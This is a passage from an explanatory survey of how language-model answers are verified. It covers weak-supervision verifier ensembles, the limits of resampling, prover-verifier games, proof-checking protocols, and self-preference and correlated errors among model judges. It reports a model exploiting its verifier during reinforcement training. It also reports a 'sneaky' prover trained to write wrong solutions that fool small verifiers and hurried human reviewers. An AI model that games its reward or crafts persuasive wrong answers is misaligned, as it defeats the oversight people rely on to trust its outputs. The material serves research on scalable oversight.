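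Qwen3-32B was also a stronger model than the verifier it helped train. With Qwen2.5-14B as the checker, voting still raised F1 from 61.8 to 65.1, but this was below the 66.4 from the larger checker when it was given the answers. ScalePRM therefore works without a stronger checker, but needs one to beat labels made with known answers. Models such as Qwen3-32B are usually trained on labelled maths problems, so "without ground truth" applies to the step labels but not to the checker's own training.

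A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved more when it was trained with rewards from the verifier that explains its verdicts than with rewards based on known answers (RLVR). Its average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 34.5% to 47.4% with the verifier's rewards, and to 43.9% with RLVR. On two of the benchmarks, the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations, the difference was a single problem out of 30. Rahman and colleagues had to restrict the format of solutions to stop the model from exploiting the verifier.

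The verdicts-only version scored higher on ProcessBench but was a worse source of reward in training. Training with it gave 44.1% on the six benchmarks, roughly matching RLVR, and 34.0% in a separate comparison on three of them, where RLVR reached 38%. Accuracy on a fixed set of solutions is therefore not enough to choose a verifier for training.

### Weaver and weak supervision

A developer can combine several existing verifiers instead of training a better one. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) did this with Weaver, a system described in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. Weaver uses 33 open models. Some are reward models that output a score, and others are ordinary language models asked for a yes-or-no verdict.

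Averaging verifiers' scores gives a poor verifier as much weight as a good one. Weighting verifiers by accuracy can do up to 11 points better, but measuring their accuracy normally takes many labelled answers. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted standard statistical weights with only 1% of the labels, accuracy fell by about 20 points on average. Weaver instead uses weak supervision, a family of methods that estimate how reliable several sources are from how often they agree.

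The estimate works as follows. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are correct, $t_i$ the true positive rate of verifier $i$, and $f_i$ its false positive rate. Assume that once we know whether an answer is correct, the verifiers' errors are independent. Then

$$\Pr(i \text{ accepts}) = \pi t_i + (1-\pi) f_i$$

$$\Pr(i \text{ and } j \text{ accept}) = \pi t_i t_j + (1-\pi) f_i f_j$$

Anyone can measure the left-hand sides by counting verdicts, with no labels. Let $C_{ij}$ be how much more often $i$ and $j$ both accept an answer than they would if their verdicts were unrelated. Subtracting the product of their separate acceptance rates from the second equation gives

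$$C_{ij} = \pi(1-\pi)(t_i-f_i)(t_j-f_j)$$

Verifiers that track correctness closely agree with each other more than chance would predict. Three verifiers give three equations for this agreement, one for each pair, which is enough to solve for each verifier's difference $t-f$.

Suppose half the answers are correct and the measured values are $C_{AB}=0.0875$, $C_{AC}=0.035$ and $C_{BC}=0.025$. Then

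$$(t_A-f_A)^2 = \frac{C_{AB}\,C_{AC}}{\pi(1-\pi)\,C_{BC}} = 0.49$$

so the difference for A is 0.7. If A accepts 55% of all answers, its true positive rate must be 90% and its false positive rate 20%. The same steps, with acceptance rates of 55% for B and 50% for C, give B rates of 80% and 30%, and C rates of 60% and 40%. Weaver does this for many verifiers at once, by searching for the rates that best reproduce all the observed agreements.

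The rates then determine how much each vote counts. If A and C accept an answer and B rejects it, Bayes' rule gives a 66% probability that the answer is correct. If B and C accept it and A rejects it, the probability is 33%. A simple vote would treat the two answers as equal because each wins two votes to one.

Weaver ranked 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model that does not reason at length before answering, gave to each question. The questions came from MATH-500, the college-level part of the general-knowledge test MMLU, a harder version of that test called MMLU Pro, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

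| Method | Average accuracy (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4 | 42.9 |
| Most common of 100 answers | 72.2 | 47.4 |
| Unweighted average of ten top reward models | 69.1 | 41.3 |
| Weaver | 87.7 | 72.1 |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9 | 81.0 |

Weaver's average is also slightly above the 86.7% that OpenAI's early-2025 reasoning model o3-mini achieved with one answer per question. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B generating answers and verifiers of about the same size, Weaver reached 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for choosing the most common answer. A perfect verifier would have reached 97.4% with the smaller generator, which is higher than with the larger one. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and a weaker model whose guesses vary more will pick the right option at least once in 100 attempts. On such questions, part of the gap between Weaver and a perfect verifier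 comes from lucky guesses.

Weaver still needs some labels. Saad-Falcon and colleagues labelled about 1% of the questions, or five to ten per benchmark, to estimate $\pi$ and to decide what score from a reward model counts as acceptance. With a standard cut-off of 0.5, average accuracy was 79.0%. With 1% of the labels, it was 84.5% in one of the paper's comparisons and 87.5% in another, and labelling more than 5% of the questions brought no further improvement in either. They also used labels from the benchmarks' training sets to drop any reward model that did no better than chance. Someone with questions from a new field would have no such training set to screen with.

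The screening is important because the equations don't distinguish a group of good verifiers from a group of equally bad ones. Reversing every verdict leaves the $C_{ij}$ unchanged, so the method has to assume that most verifiers are better than chance.

Shared errors are harder to deal with. If two verifiers make the same mistake, $C_{ij}$ goes up and the method overrates them both. This could well happen here, since eight of the reward models the paper lists are built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the shrinking benefit of each added verifier to shared biases on hard questions. They also report an average correlation of only about 0.03 between the verifiers' scores, which they take as a sign of useful diversity. But verifiers that track correctness well have to correlate with one another, so such a low average also suggests that many of the 33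 track it weakly.

Running dozens of models on 100 answers takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation by at least 97%. Because it learned from Weaver's scores, it also inherits Weaver's mistakes.

### Why more attempts stop helping

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) explains why generating new answers until one passes a good but imperfect verifier soon stops helping. When all questions are equally hard, the verifier's precision caps the accuracy that resampling can reach. When some questions are easier than others, precision falls as attempts continue, because the questions still open after several rejections are mostly hard ones.

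Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. The generator gets 90% of the easy ones right and 5% of the hard ones. The verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, so it rejects 9% of answers to easy questions and 85.5% of answers to hard ones. After one rejection, the chance that the question is hard rises from 50% to 90%. The table shows what to expect from each further attempt after the verifier has rejected all the earlier ones.

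| Attempt | Chance that the question is hard (%) | Accepted and correct (%) | Accepted and wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 47.5 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 90 | 13.1 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 99 | 5.9 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 99.9 | 5.1 | 9.5 |

An answer accepted on the third attempt or later is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. If it does four times as much harm, one attempt is best, and at ten times the harm it's better not to answer at all. If wrong answers do no harm, continuing raises the share of questions answered correctly from 47.5% to a limit of about 67%. But the system then answers the other 33% incorrectly, and precision drops from 90% to 67%.

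Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in programming. They sampled at least 200 programs per model for each HumanEval task, used the benchmark's original unit tests as the verifier, and checked the accepted programs with a much larger set of tests. When they counted the harm of a faulty program as four times the benefit of a working one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. For some models the false positives grew only slowly with further attempts, and they couldn't explain why the models differed.

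Weaker models also wrote a larger share of programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Even with unlimited attempts, several models were less accurate than GPT-4o was with one. These results and Zhou and colleagues' finding that weak generators' errors are easier to detect can both hold, because the studies used different measures and verifiers. Zhou and colleagues measured the false positive rate, while Stroebl and colleagues measured precision, which also falls when the generator is seldom right. Stroebl and colleagues also used a fixed set of tests as the verifier, which misses any error the tests don't cover, however obvious.

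Picking the highest-scoring answer from a large pool can go wrong too. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose until the verifier had about 400 solutions to choose from, then began to fall. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. In tests with up to 1,024 answers, Weaver kept improving as the pool grew, probably because a wrong answer has to score highly with many verifiers at once. This helps less when the verifiers make similar errors.

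### How much labelled data each method needs

The table lists the labels each method uses. It excludes labels used to train the underlying language models and labels used only to measure the final results.

| Method | Labelled data | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifier (Cobbe and colleagues) | Known answers to 7,500 problems | Marking 750,000 sampled solutions for training |
| Process verifier with human labels (Lightman and colleagues) | About 800,000 step labels on 12,000 problems | Training the verifier |
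| Process verifier with rollouts (*Math-Shepherd*) | One known answer per training problem | Turning completed solutions into step labels |
| Verifier that explains its verdict (*Generative Verifiers*) | One known answer per training problem | Producing the sample critiques for training |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 (Shao and colleagues) | Expert scores for a sample of proofs and of verifier analyses | Early training of the verifier and meta-verifier; no new expert labels in the last two rounds |
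| ScalePRM (Rahman and colleagues) | None for the step labels; human-marked solutions in ProcessBench | Choosing which version to use as a reward |
| Weaver (Saad-Falcon and colleagues) | Labels for about 1% of the questions, plus benchmark training sets | Estimating the share of correct answers, setting cut-offs and screening out poor verifiers |
| Resampling against unit tests (Stroebl and colleagues) | Human-written tests for every task | Accepting or rejecting each program |

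## Training models to give answers that can be checked

The verifiers in the previous section have to judge whatever the generator writes. Developers can also train the generator to write answers that a weaker checker can follow.

The theory of interactive proofs, which dates from the 1980s, studies settings in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that an answer is correct. Completeness means that for every correct answer, some prover has an argument that the verifier accepts. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a wrong answer whatever argument the prover gives.

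Completeness and soundness resemble a high true positive rate and a low false positive rate, but those rates only describe the answers a given generator writes. Soundness has to hold for every possible argument, including those a prover finds by searching for the verifier's weaknesses. A model trained against a sound verifier could not learn to get wrong answers accepted, so the third premise would hold automatically.

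### Rewarding only the final answer

Training a model to be correct can make its answers harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions became longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, were reliable on solutions from before the training but slower and less accurate on later ones, especially for problems the model often got wrong.

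Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found a similar problem with Qwen2.5-3B on 40 automatically scored tasks. They deleted the answer from the model's written reasoning and asked GPT-4o-mini to work it out, once with the question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer. RLVR lowered sufficiency on 17 tasks. On tasks where the reasoning ended up uninformative, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well, so the text that a checker would read contributed little to performance. Adding a reward for informative reasoning fixed this without reducing accuracy.

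Larger models show a weak tendency in the same direction. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models part of a correct solution written by one of 12 open reasoning models and tested whether they could finish it. Solutions from more accurate models tended to help less (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for helpfulness, although Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first. These experiments measure whether good reasoning helps a weaker reader, not how easily a persuasive but wrong solution would mislead one.

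### The prover-verifier game

To train for both properties, Kirchner and colleagues used a game between a prover and a much smaller verifier. Different prompts gave the prover two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it tried to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept. As the "sneaky" prover, it tried to write wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. In the main experiments, the verifier used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's pre-training compute. Each round had two phases:

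1. The verifier started from its original weights and learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its training data combined solutions from the original prover with solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover also started afresh and learned by reinforcement to satisfy the new verifier, in both roles and on a separate set of problems.

The prover wrote several solutions to each problem in a given role. If $v$ is the verifier's score for one of them and $m$ is the average score, the reward was

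$$R = \begin{cases} \pm(v-m) & \text{if } v>m \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sign is positive if the helpful prover is right or the sneaky prover is wrong, and negative otherwise. The helpful prover therefore loses a full point for a correct solution with a below-average score, which can be worse than the penalty for a convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues put persuasion first because training worked better in practice than when they put correctness first. They suspect that with correctness first, the two provers drifted into different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

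Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. To check that the verifier had improved, the researchers trained new provers to attack it, using three different rewards. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size stayed vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4. These results are good evidence of greater robustness, but they don't establish soundness, since a different attack might still work.

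Training in the game was unstable when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover. When the two were the same size, the verifier did not become more robust in later rounds, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict the verifier's mistakes.

The contractors still had 45 seconds per solution, and over the rounds they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and more of them were correct. The sneaky prover's errors became subtler, and contractors caught fewer of them, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If the result is right, small models and hurried people miss some of the same errors. That would explain why training against a small verifier helped people, but it would also mean that arguments that fool the verifier are more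 likely to fool a person.

The helpful prover was about 60% accurate, compared with about 80% for a model trained only for correctness, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). This loss of accuracy is known as the legibility tax.

Both phases of training used ground-truth labels. The verifier learned from them which solutions were correct, and the prover's reward depended on whether its answer was right. In another version, the prover's reward was only the verifier's score, but the verifier still trained on labels. That version made verifiers somewhat more robust, but a pilot study with similar flaws found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that solutions would also be easier to check on questions without labels but did not test this, so the method depends on the fourth premise.

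### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and another explain the solution. Kim and Lee built such a system, first training a solver for accuracy and then keeping it fixed. A faithful translator rewrote the solver's solutions in a form that a verifier could check, without changing the final answer. A sneaky translator saw the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

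In the theoretical version of the game, the verifier commits to a strategy first and the translators respond as well as they can. At an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its own strategy. Kim and Lee prove that the game is at equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound. If the verifier accepted some wrong solution, the sneaky translator would gain by writing it, and the verifier would do better with a strategy that rejected it.

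The proof assumes that the verifier could, in principle, classify every solution correctly. A verifier that good could ignore the explanation, solve the problem itself and compare answers. The theorem therefore shows that the game rewards the right behaviour, but it doesn't show that a small verifier can learn that behaviour.

Kim and Lee tested the method on school maths problems, with Llama-2-7B as solver and translator and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as verifier.

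| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before training | 9.6 |
| Trained solver | 57.0 |
| Trained solver with translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

The loss of accuracy disappears, but this was almost guaranteed because the faithful translator's prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary game may also have done badly because its prover couldn't reason privately before writing a solution. Their training also used labels.

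Whether the translations became easier to check matters more, but Kim and Lee did not test this with people. In the second round, the sneaky translator needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust. But one of their examples is discouraging. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, both translators worked out 42 and 126. The sneaky translator then answered 126, while the faithful one answered 168 without showing the addition, the only step that would show a reader which answer was right. This is a single example, but it shows that a shorter explanation isn't always easier to check.

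### Proofs that a program can check

A learned verifier may fail against an attack that nobody has tried. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, avoid this by using a hand-written program as the verifier and proving mathematically that it is sound. Write $F^*(x)$ for the correct answer to question $x$. Completeness requires an honest prover $P^*$ that always convinces the verifier $V$ of $F^*(x)$. Soundness requires that for every prover $P$, every question $x$ and every wrong answer $y$,

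$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ after questioning } P] \le s$$

where $s$ is a small error probability. This holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how the verifier works.

A prover can give a short, easily checked proof that a number is the greatest common divisor of two others. To show that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the prover can point out that 18 divides both and that $4 \times 252 - 5 \times 198 = 18$. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 18, so it can't be larger than 18. The verifier only has to do two divisions, two multiplications and a subtraction.

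A user who knows only that a model is right 90% of the time can't tell whether a particular answer is correct. With a sound verifier, the user can check that answer, and a wrong one passes with probability at most $s$. The model may not be able to prove all its correct answers. Amit and colleagues define a model's verifiability as the share of questions on which it gives an answer and proves it to the verifier. If this share is $\beta$, the model's accuracy is at least $\beta - s$.

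Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such a model. In the first, the model imitates recorded exchanges in which a prover convinced the verifier. In the second, the model tries to convince the verifier and learns from its successes, which works only if it already succeeds sometimes. They regard RLVR as a later implementation of the second method. They trained a small model to compute greatest common divisors and prove the results, and one version reached 96% verifiability, according to a third-party summary, Papernotes' *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*.

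The second method needs no answer key, but someone has to know how to write the verifier, which is a mechanical test of correctness. The guarantee also assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person reviewing an answer may make mistakes.

### One prover and a human oracle

Many tasks combine human judgments with steps that a program can check. Theorists model the human as an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can inspect. They can model a database or the web the same way. Human experts' time is expensive, so the verifier should ask them far fewer questions than the full task requires.

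Debate between two provers can check computations that query an oracle. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that this requires two equally capable models with the right incentives, and that one of them must be truthful. They argue that for some tasks a single prover is enough, even if it is dishonest. No single-prover method can work for every task, because if the result could change with any one of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore give protocols for two special cases.

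In the first case, the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. The simplest protocol works as follows:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and records every question to the oracle and every answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which prevents it from changing the record later.
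2. The prover shows, using a standard cryptographic method, that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random and puts those questions to the oracle itself.

If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the recorded answers are false, the chance that the sample contains none of them is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon}$, which is below 14%. If fewer are false, the result is still correct because the computation is robust to that many errors. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the verifier checks 200 answers, whether the computation used ten thousand oracle answers or ten million. Checking 500 would reduce the chance of missing all the false answers to below 1%.

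In the second case, the oracle's answers are the values of a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree on at most $d$ points. If the prover's answers came from the wrong polynomial, checking one point chosen at random from a vast number would almost certainly reveal the error, so the verifier needs to ask only one question.

### Which everyday questions qualify

Chen, Kalai and Xi consider robustness a natural requirement when the oracle is human, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a single judgment isn't very meaningful. But one of their motivating examples, checking that every passage of a long legal contract is correct, is not robust. If one clause in a 1,000-clause contract is harmful and the prover marks it as fine, a random check of 200 clauses misses it 80% of the time.

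Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer, but they leave open how to turn this idea into a precise theory. Simple repetition protects against scattered human errors. It doesn't solve the contract problem, because a dishonest prover can concentrate its false answers where they matter. With nine readers per clause, there are 9,000 judgments, and the prover can reverse the verdict on one clause by falsifying five of them. The computation can therefore tolerate at most four false judgments, so the protocol would need to sample 4,500 judgments, while reading the whole contract once takes only 1,000.

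The protocol is better suited to questions about a clear overall pattern. Suppose a company asks whether most of its 10,000 customer reviews complain about battery life, and 70% do. A prover would have to falsify about 2,000 judgments to reverse the answer, and a small random sample would expose that. But the company could also read a random sample of reviews without a prover. The protocol is more useful for a long calculation that depends on many judgments, where changing a few of them wouldn't change the result.

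The answer to a question such as whether a train runs on Sundays may depend on one timetable entry. Such an answer isn't robust, but the verifier only has to look up that entry to check it.

The polynomial condition is harder to meet outside mathematics. Any finite database can be turned into a low-degree polynomial, but the verifier must be able to query it at points that don't correspond to any entry. The values at those points generally depend on the entire database, so a trusted party would have to compute them. A human expert has no comparable way to supply a value at a point that doesn't correspond to a real question.

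Both protocols also require a precise description of the computation. A user who asks why a company failed, or which treatment to choose, usually can't specify which judgments to collect and how to combine them. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open whether a single prover could convince a verifier who has no such description.

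## Why a model misses errors in its own answers

A model may accept its own mistake for three reasons. It may lack the knowledge needed to answer correctly, and so be unable to notice the error. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, for example, will approve that answer no matter who gives it. The model may also have a faulty habit of reasoning, such as forgetting negative solutions, and repeat it while checking. Or it may rate the text higher because it recognises it as its own. Studies often report all three as "self-preference", but a remedy for one may not help with the others.

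For someone who only wants reliable answers, each case does the same harm by raising the false positive rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, suppose the checker shares many of the generator's misconceptions and accepts 60% of the wrong answers instead of 20%.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Wrong answers | 420 | 280 | 700 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

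Precision falls from 65.9% to 39.1%, and the verifier gain from 35.9 points to 9.1.

### Checking its own answers, its family's and other families'

Lu and colleagues measured how much the checker's relation to the generator matters. They tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks covering school and competition mathematics, logic puzzles, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, common sense and specialist knowledge. The main comparison used 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Each model judged its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from models in other families. It reasoned in writing before each verdict.

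Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from other model families. More accurate problem solvers gave more accurate verdicts overall, but they accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family and slightly fewer of those from other families. The strongest models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers.

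Gains were larger on mathematics and logic tasks than on factual ones, but self-checking added little on any task. When Lu and colleagues had 144 generator-checker pairs retry rejected answers up to ten times, the improvement closely followed the verifier gain.

Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a raw text predictor to follow instructions and work through problems. The post-trained models solved far more problems and were better at checking answers from other model families, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking their own answers.

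Lu and colleagues think this is because reasoning models already check their work while solving. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This could also explain the higher false positive rate. Suppose a model makes 400 mistakes and catches 250 before it finishes. Its checking missed the other 150, so a second check of the same kind will probably miss most of them too.

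The explanation is plausible but untested. A solution that contains "wait" doesn't necessarily contain a successful correction, and the four families differ in many other ways. A better test would be to stop a model from checking its work as it solves a problem and measure whether a separate check then becomes more useful.

The advantage of checking other families is probably also smaller than it looks, because the averages don't hold the generator's strength constant. A strong model's own answers leave little room for improvement, while many of the answers it checks from other families come from weaker models, which make more errors. Zhou and colleagues found that those errors are also easier to detect.

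Lu and colleagues tested whether resemblance itself was the problem by turning the solutions of 12 models into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measuring how close each pair of models was. The checker accepted more wrong answers when the pair's solutions were more similar. Across the 108 pairs from different families, the verifier gain fell as similarity rose. But two strong models will often write similar solutions because both are right, so generator strength may also account for part of this pattern.

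### Believing a wrong answer or favouring it

Early work pointed to self-recognition as an explanation. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that the better a model could pick out its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text. But they studied summaries, and it's hard to establish whether a preference for one summary over another is mistaken.

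Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks with known answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, without being told which model had written each. Strong models mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were better. On MATH-500 questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the times it chose its own. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time.

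A model that believes a wrong answer would choose it whoever had written it, so that 86% may not be favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations. They took questions that the judge had answered worse than a rival model and measured how likely it was to vote for its own answer. Then they replaced that answer with one from a third model that had also done worse than the rival, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for the replacement. Only the difference between the two probabilities counts as favouritism.

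Over 37,448 comparisons, this control removed 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured, and about half the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining self-preference was uneven, as these examples show.

| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing its own wrong answer (%) | Excess over another model's wrong answer (points) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
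| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 18.7 | −12.6 | 210 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH-500 | 21.4 | −3.8 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4 | 23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH-500 | 54.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0 | 19.3 | 50 |

Some large models seem to favour their own errors, but strong models make few errors, so the samples are small. On mathematics, most judges showed no clear bias of this kind.

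This result reduces the concern about bias but not the concern about self-checking, because a judge that finds another model's wrong answer as convincing as its own still accepts a wrong answer. The control also can't fully separate the three causes. When two models share a reasoning habit, the judge will find both their wrong answers convincing, so the subtraction removes the effect of that habit along with the effect of missing knowledge. The remaining excess could come from recognising the text or from habits specific to that model.

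### Rating work in the conversation that produced it

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, isolated a different effect by keeping the text fixed and changing where the model saw it. They asked models to fix reported bugs in real software projects and to rate each fix for correctness. The projects' tests showed which fixes worked. In one condition, the model saw the fix in a new conversation, as a user's submission. In the others, it rated the fix right after writing it, either in the same reply or in the next one.

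When the model rated fixes in a fresh conversation, it gave a randomly chosen working fix a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it gave the rating in the next reply and 89% when it gave it in the same reply. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for fixes that didn't work.

Missing knowledge can't explain the drop, because the text and the model's knowledge were the same in each condition. The drop also doesn't depend on telling the model that it wrote the text. In a related test on code with security flaws, telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code barely changed its ratings. The effect required the code to appear as the model's own earlier reply, and it was strongest when the model had actually written the code.

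Developers who test a checker before using it can therefore overestimate its accuracy. The usual test is a fixed set of answers, often written by people or other models. On fixes from another model, the ratings were right 99% of the time, even when the conversation presented the fixes as the rater's own work. A developer who relied on such a test would expect 99% accuracy and get about 90%. Khullar and colleagues' paper identifies one model as the rater in its text and another in a figure, so this comparison may mix two raters. However, the same pattern appeared across several models.

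A model checking its own answers in a fresh conversation could score high partly by telling easy bugs from hard ones, which wouldn't help it choose between several fixes for the same bug. The 99% therefore doesn't show that this kind of self-checking is nearly perfect.

### The dispute over self-correction

Correcting an answer is harder than rating it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues found that when models of the time reviewed and revised their own reasoning without outside feedback, accuracy often failed to improve and sometimes fell.

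Self-correction can lower accuracy even when the model's verdicts on its answers are better than chance. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the model rejects 10% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It then revises the 140 rejected answers, 80 of which were correct. If half the revisions are correct, accuracy drops from 80% to 79%. If the rejected answers were discarded instead, accuracy among the remaining 860 would be about 84%. Results on self-correction and self-verification can therefore differ without contradicting each other.

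Newer models are trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, which also rewards catching mistakes along the way. Models such as Qwen3 now pause to reconsider in nearly every solution, and they can correct themselves. Yet a separate round of self-checking adds little to their answers, so the practical advice from 2023 still holds, though probably for a different reason. Older models couldn't find many of their errors, whereas newer ones have already corrected most of the errors they can find before the separate check begins.

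Whether a model corrects an error also depends on who seems to have made it. Khullar and colleagues cite Tsui and colleagues (2025), who found that models corrected errors supplied from outside but failed to correct identical errors in their own output.

### Different models make the same mistakes

The natural response is to have another model check the answer. The first checker accepted 20% of wrong answers. If a second checker has the same error rates but makes its errors independently, and both must accept an answer, they accept 243 correct and 28 wrong answers, and precision rises from 65.9% to 89.7%. If the second checker makes exactly the same errors as the first, precision stays at 65.9%.

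Different models' errors are partly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

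Picking at random is a low bar, because question writers include wrong options that are meant to tempt people. Some agreement would occur between models that had nothing in common. The rise with accuracy is harder to dismiss, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found it with a stricter measure. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be how often two models choose the same option and $c_{\text{exp}}$ how often they would do so if they were equally accurate but independent. Their similarity is

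$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For two models that each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly, the expected agreement is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2/3$, or about 41%. If they actually agree on 70% of questions, $\kappa$ is 0.49. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just its top choice. Among 130 models, similarity rose with capability even though Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. Harder questions accounted for little of the trend.

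Judges also gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. Goel and colleagues found this in all nine judges they tested, which marked written answers from a range of models without seeing the correct answers. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the same test (51% against 41%). The link held after the researchers controlled for accuracy, which supports Lu and colleagues' result and removes one of the main doubts about it. It remains a correlation, since nobody has made a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

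It is unclear why models from different companies make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found strongly correlated forecasting errors in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes, but doesn't test these explanations.

Correlation quickly reduces the value of adding models. If $N$ models have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

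$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models, which makes ten copies worth 1.4 independent forecasters and ten different models worth 2.2. At a correlation of 0.40, no number of models is worth more than 2.5. Forecasts may exaggerate the problem, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once.

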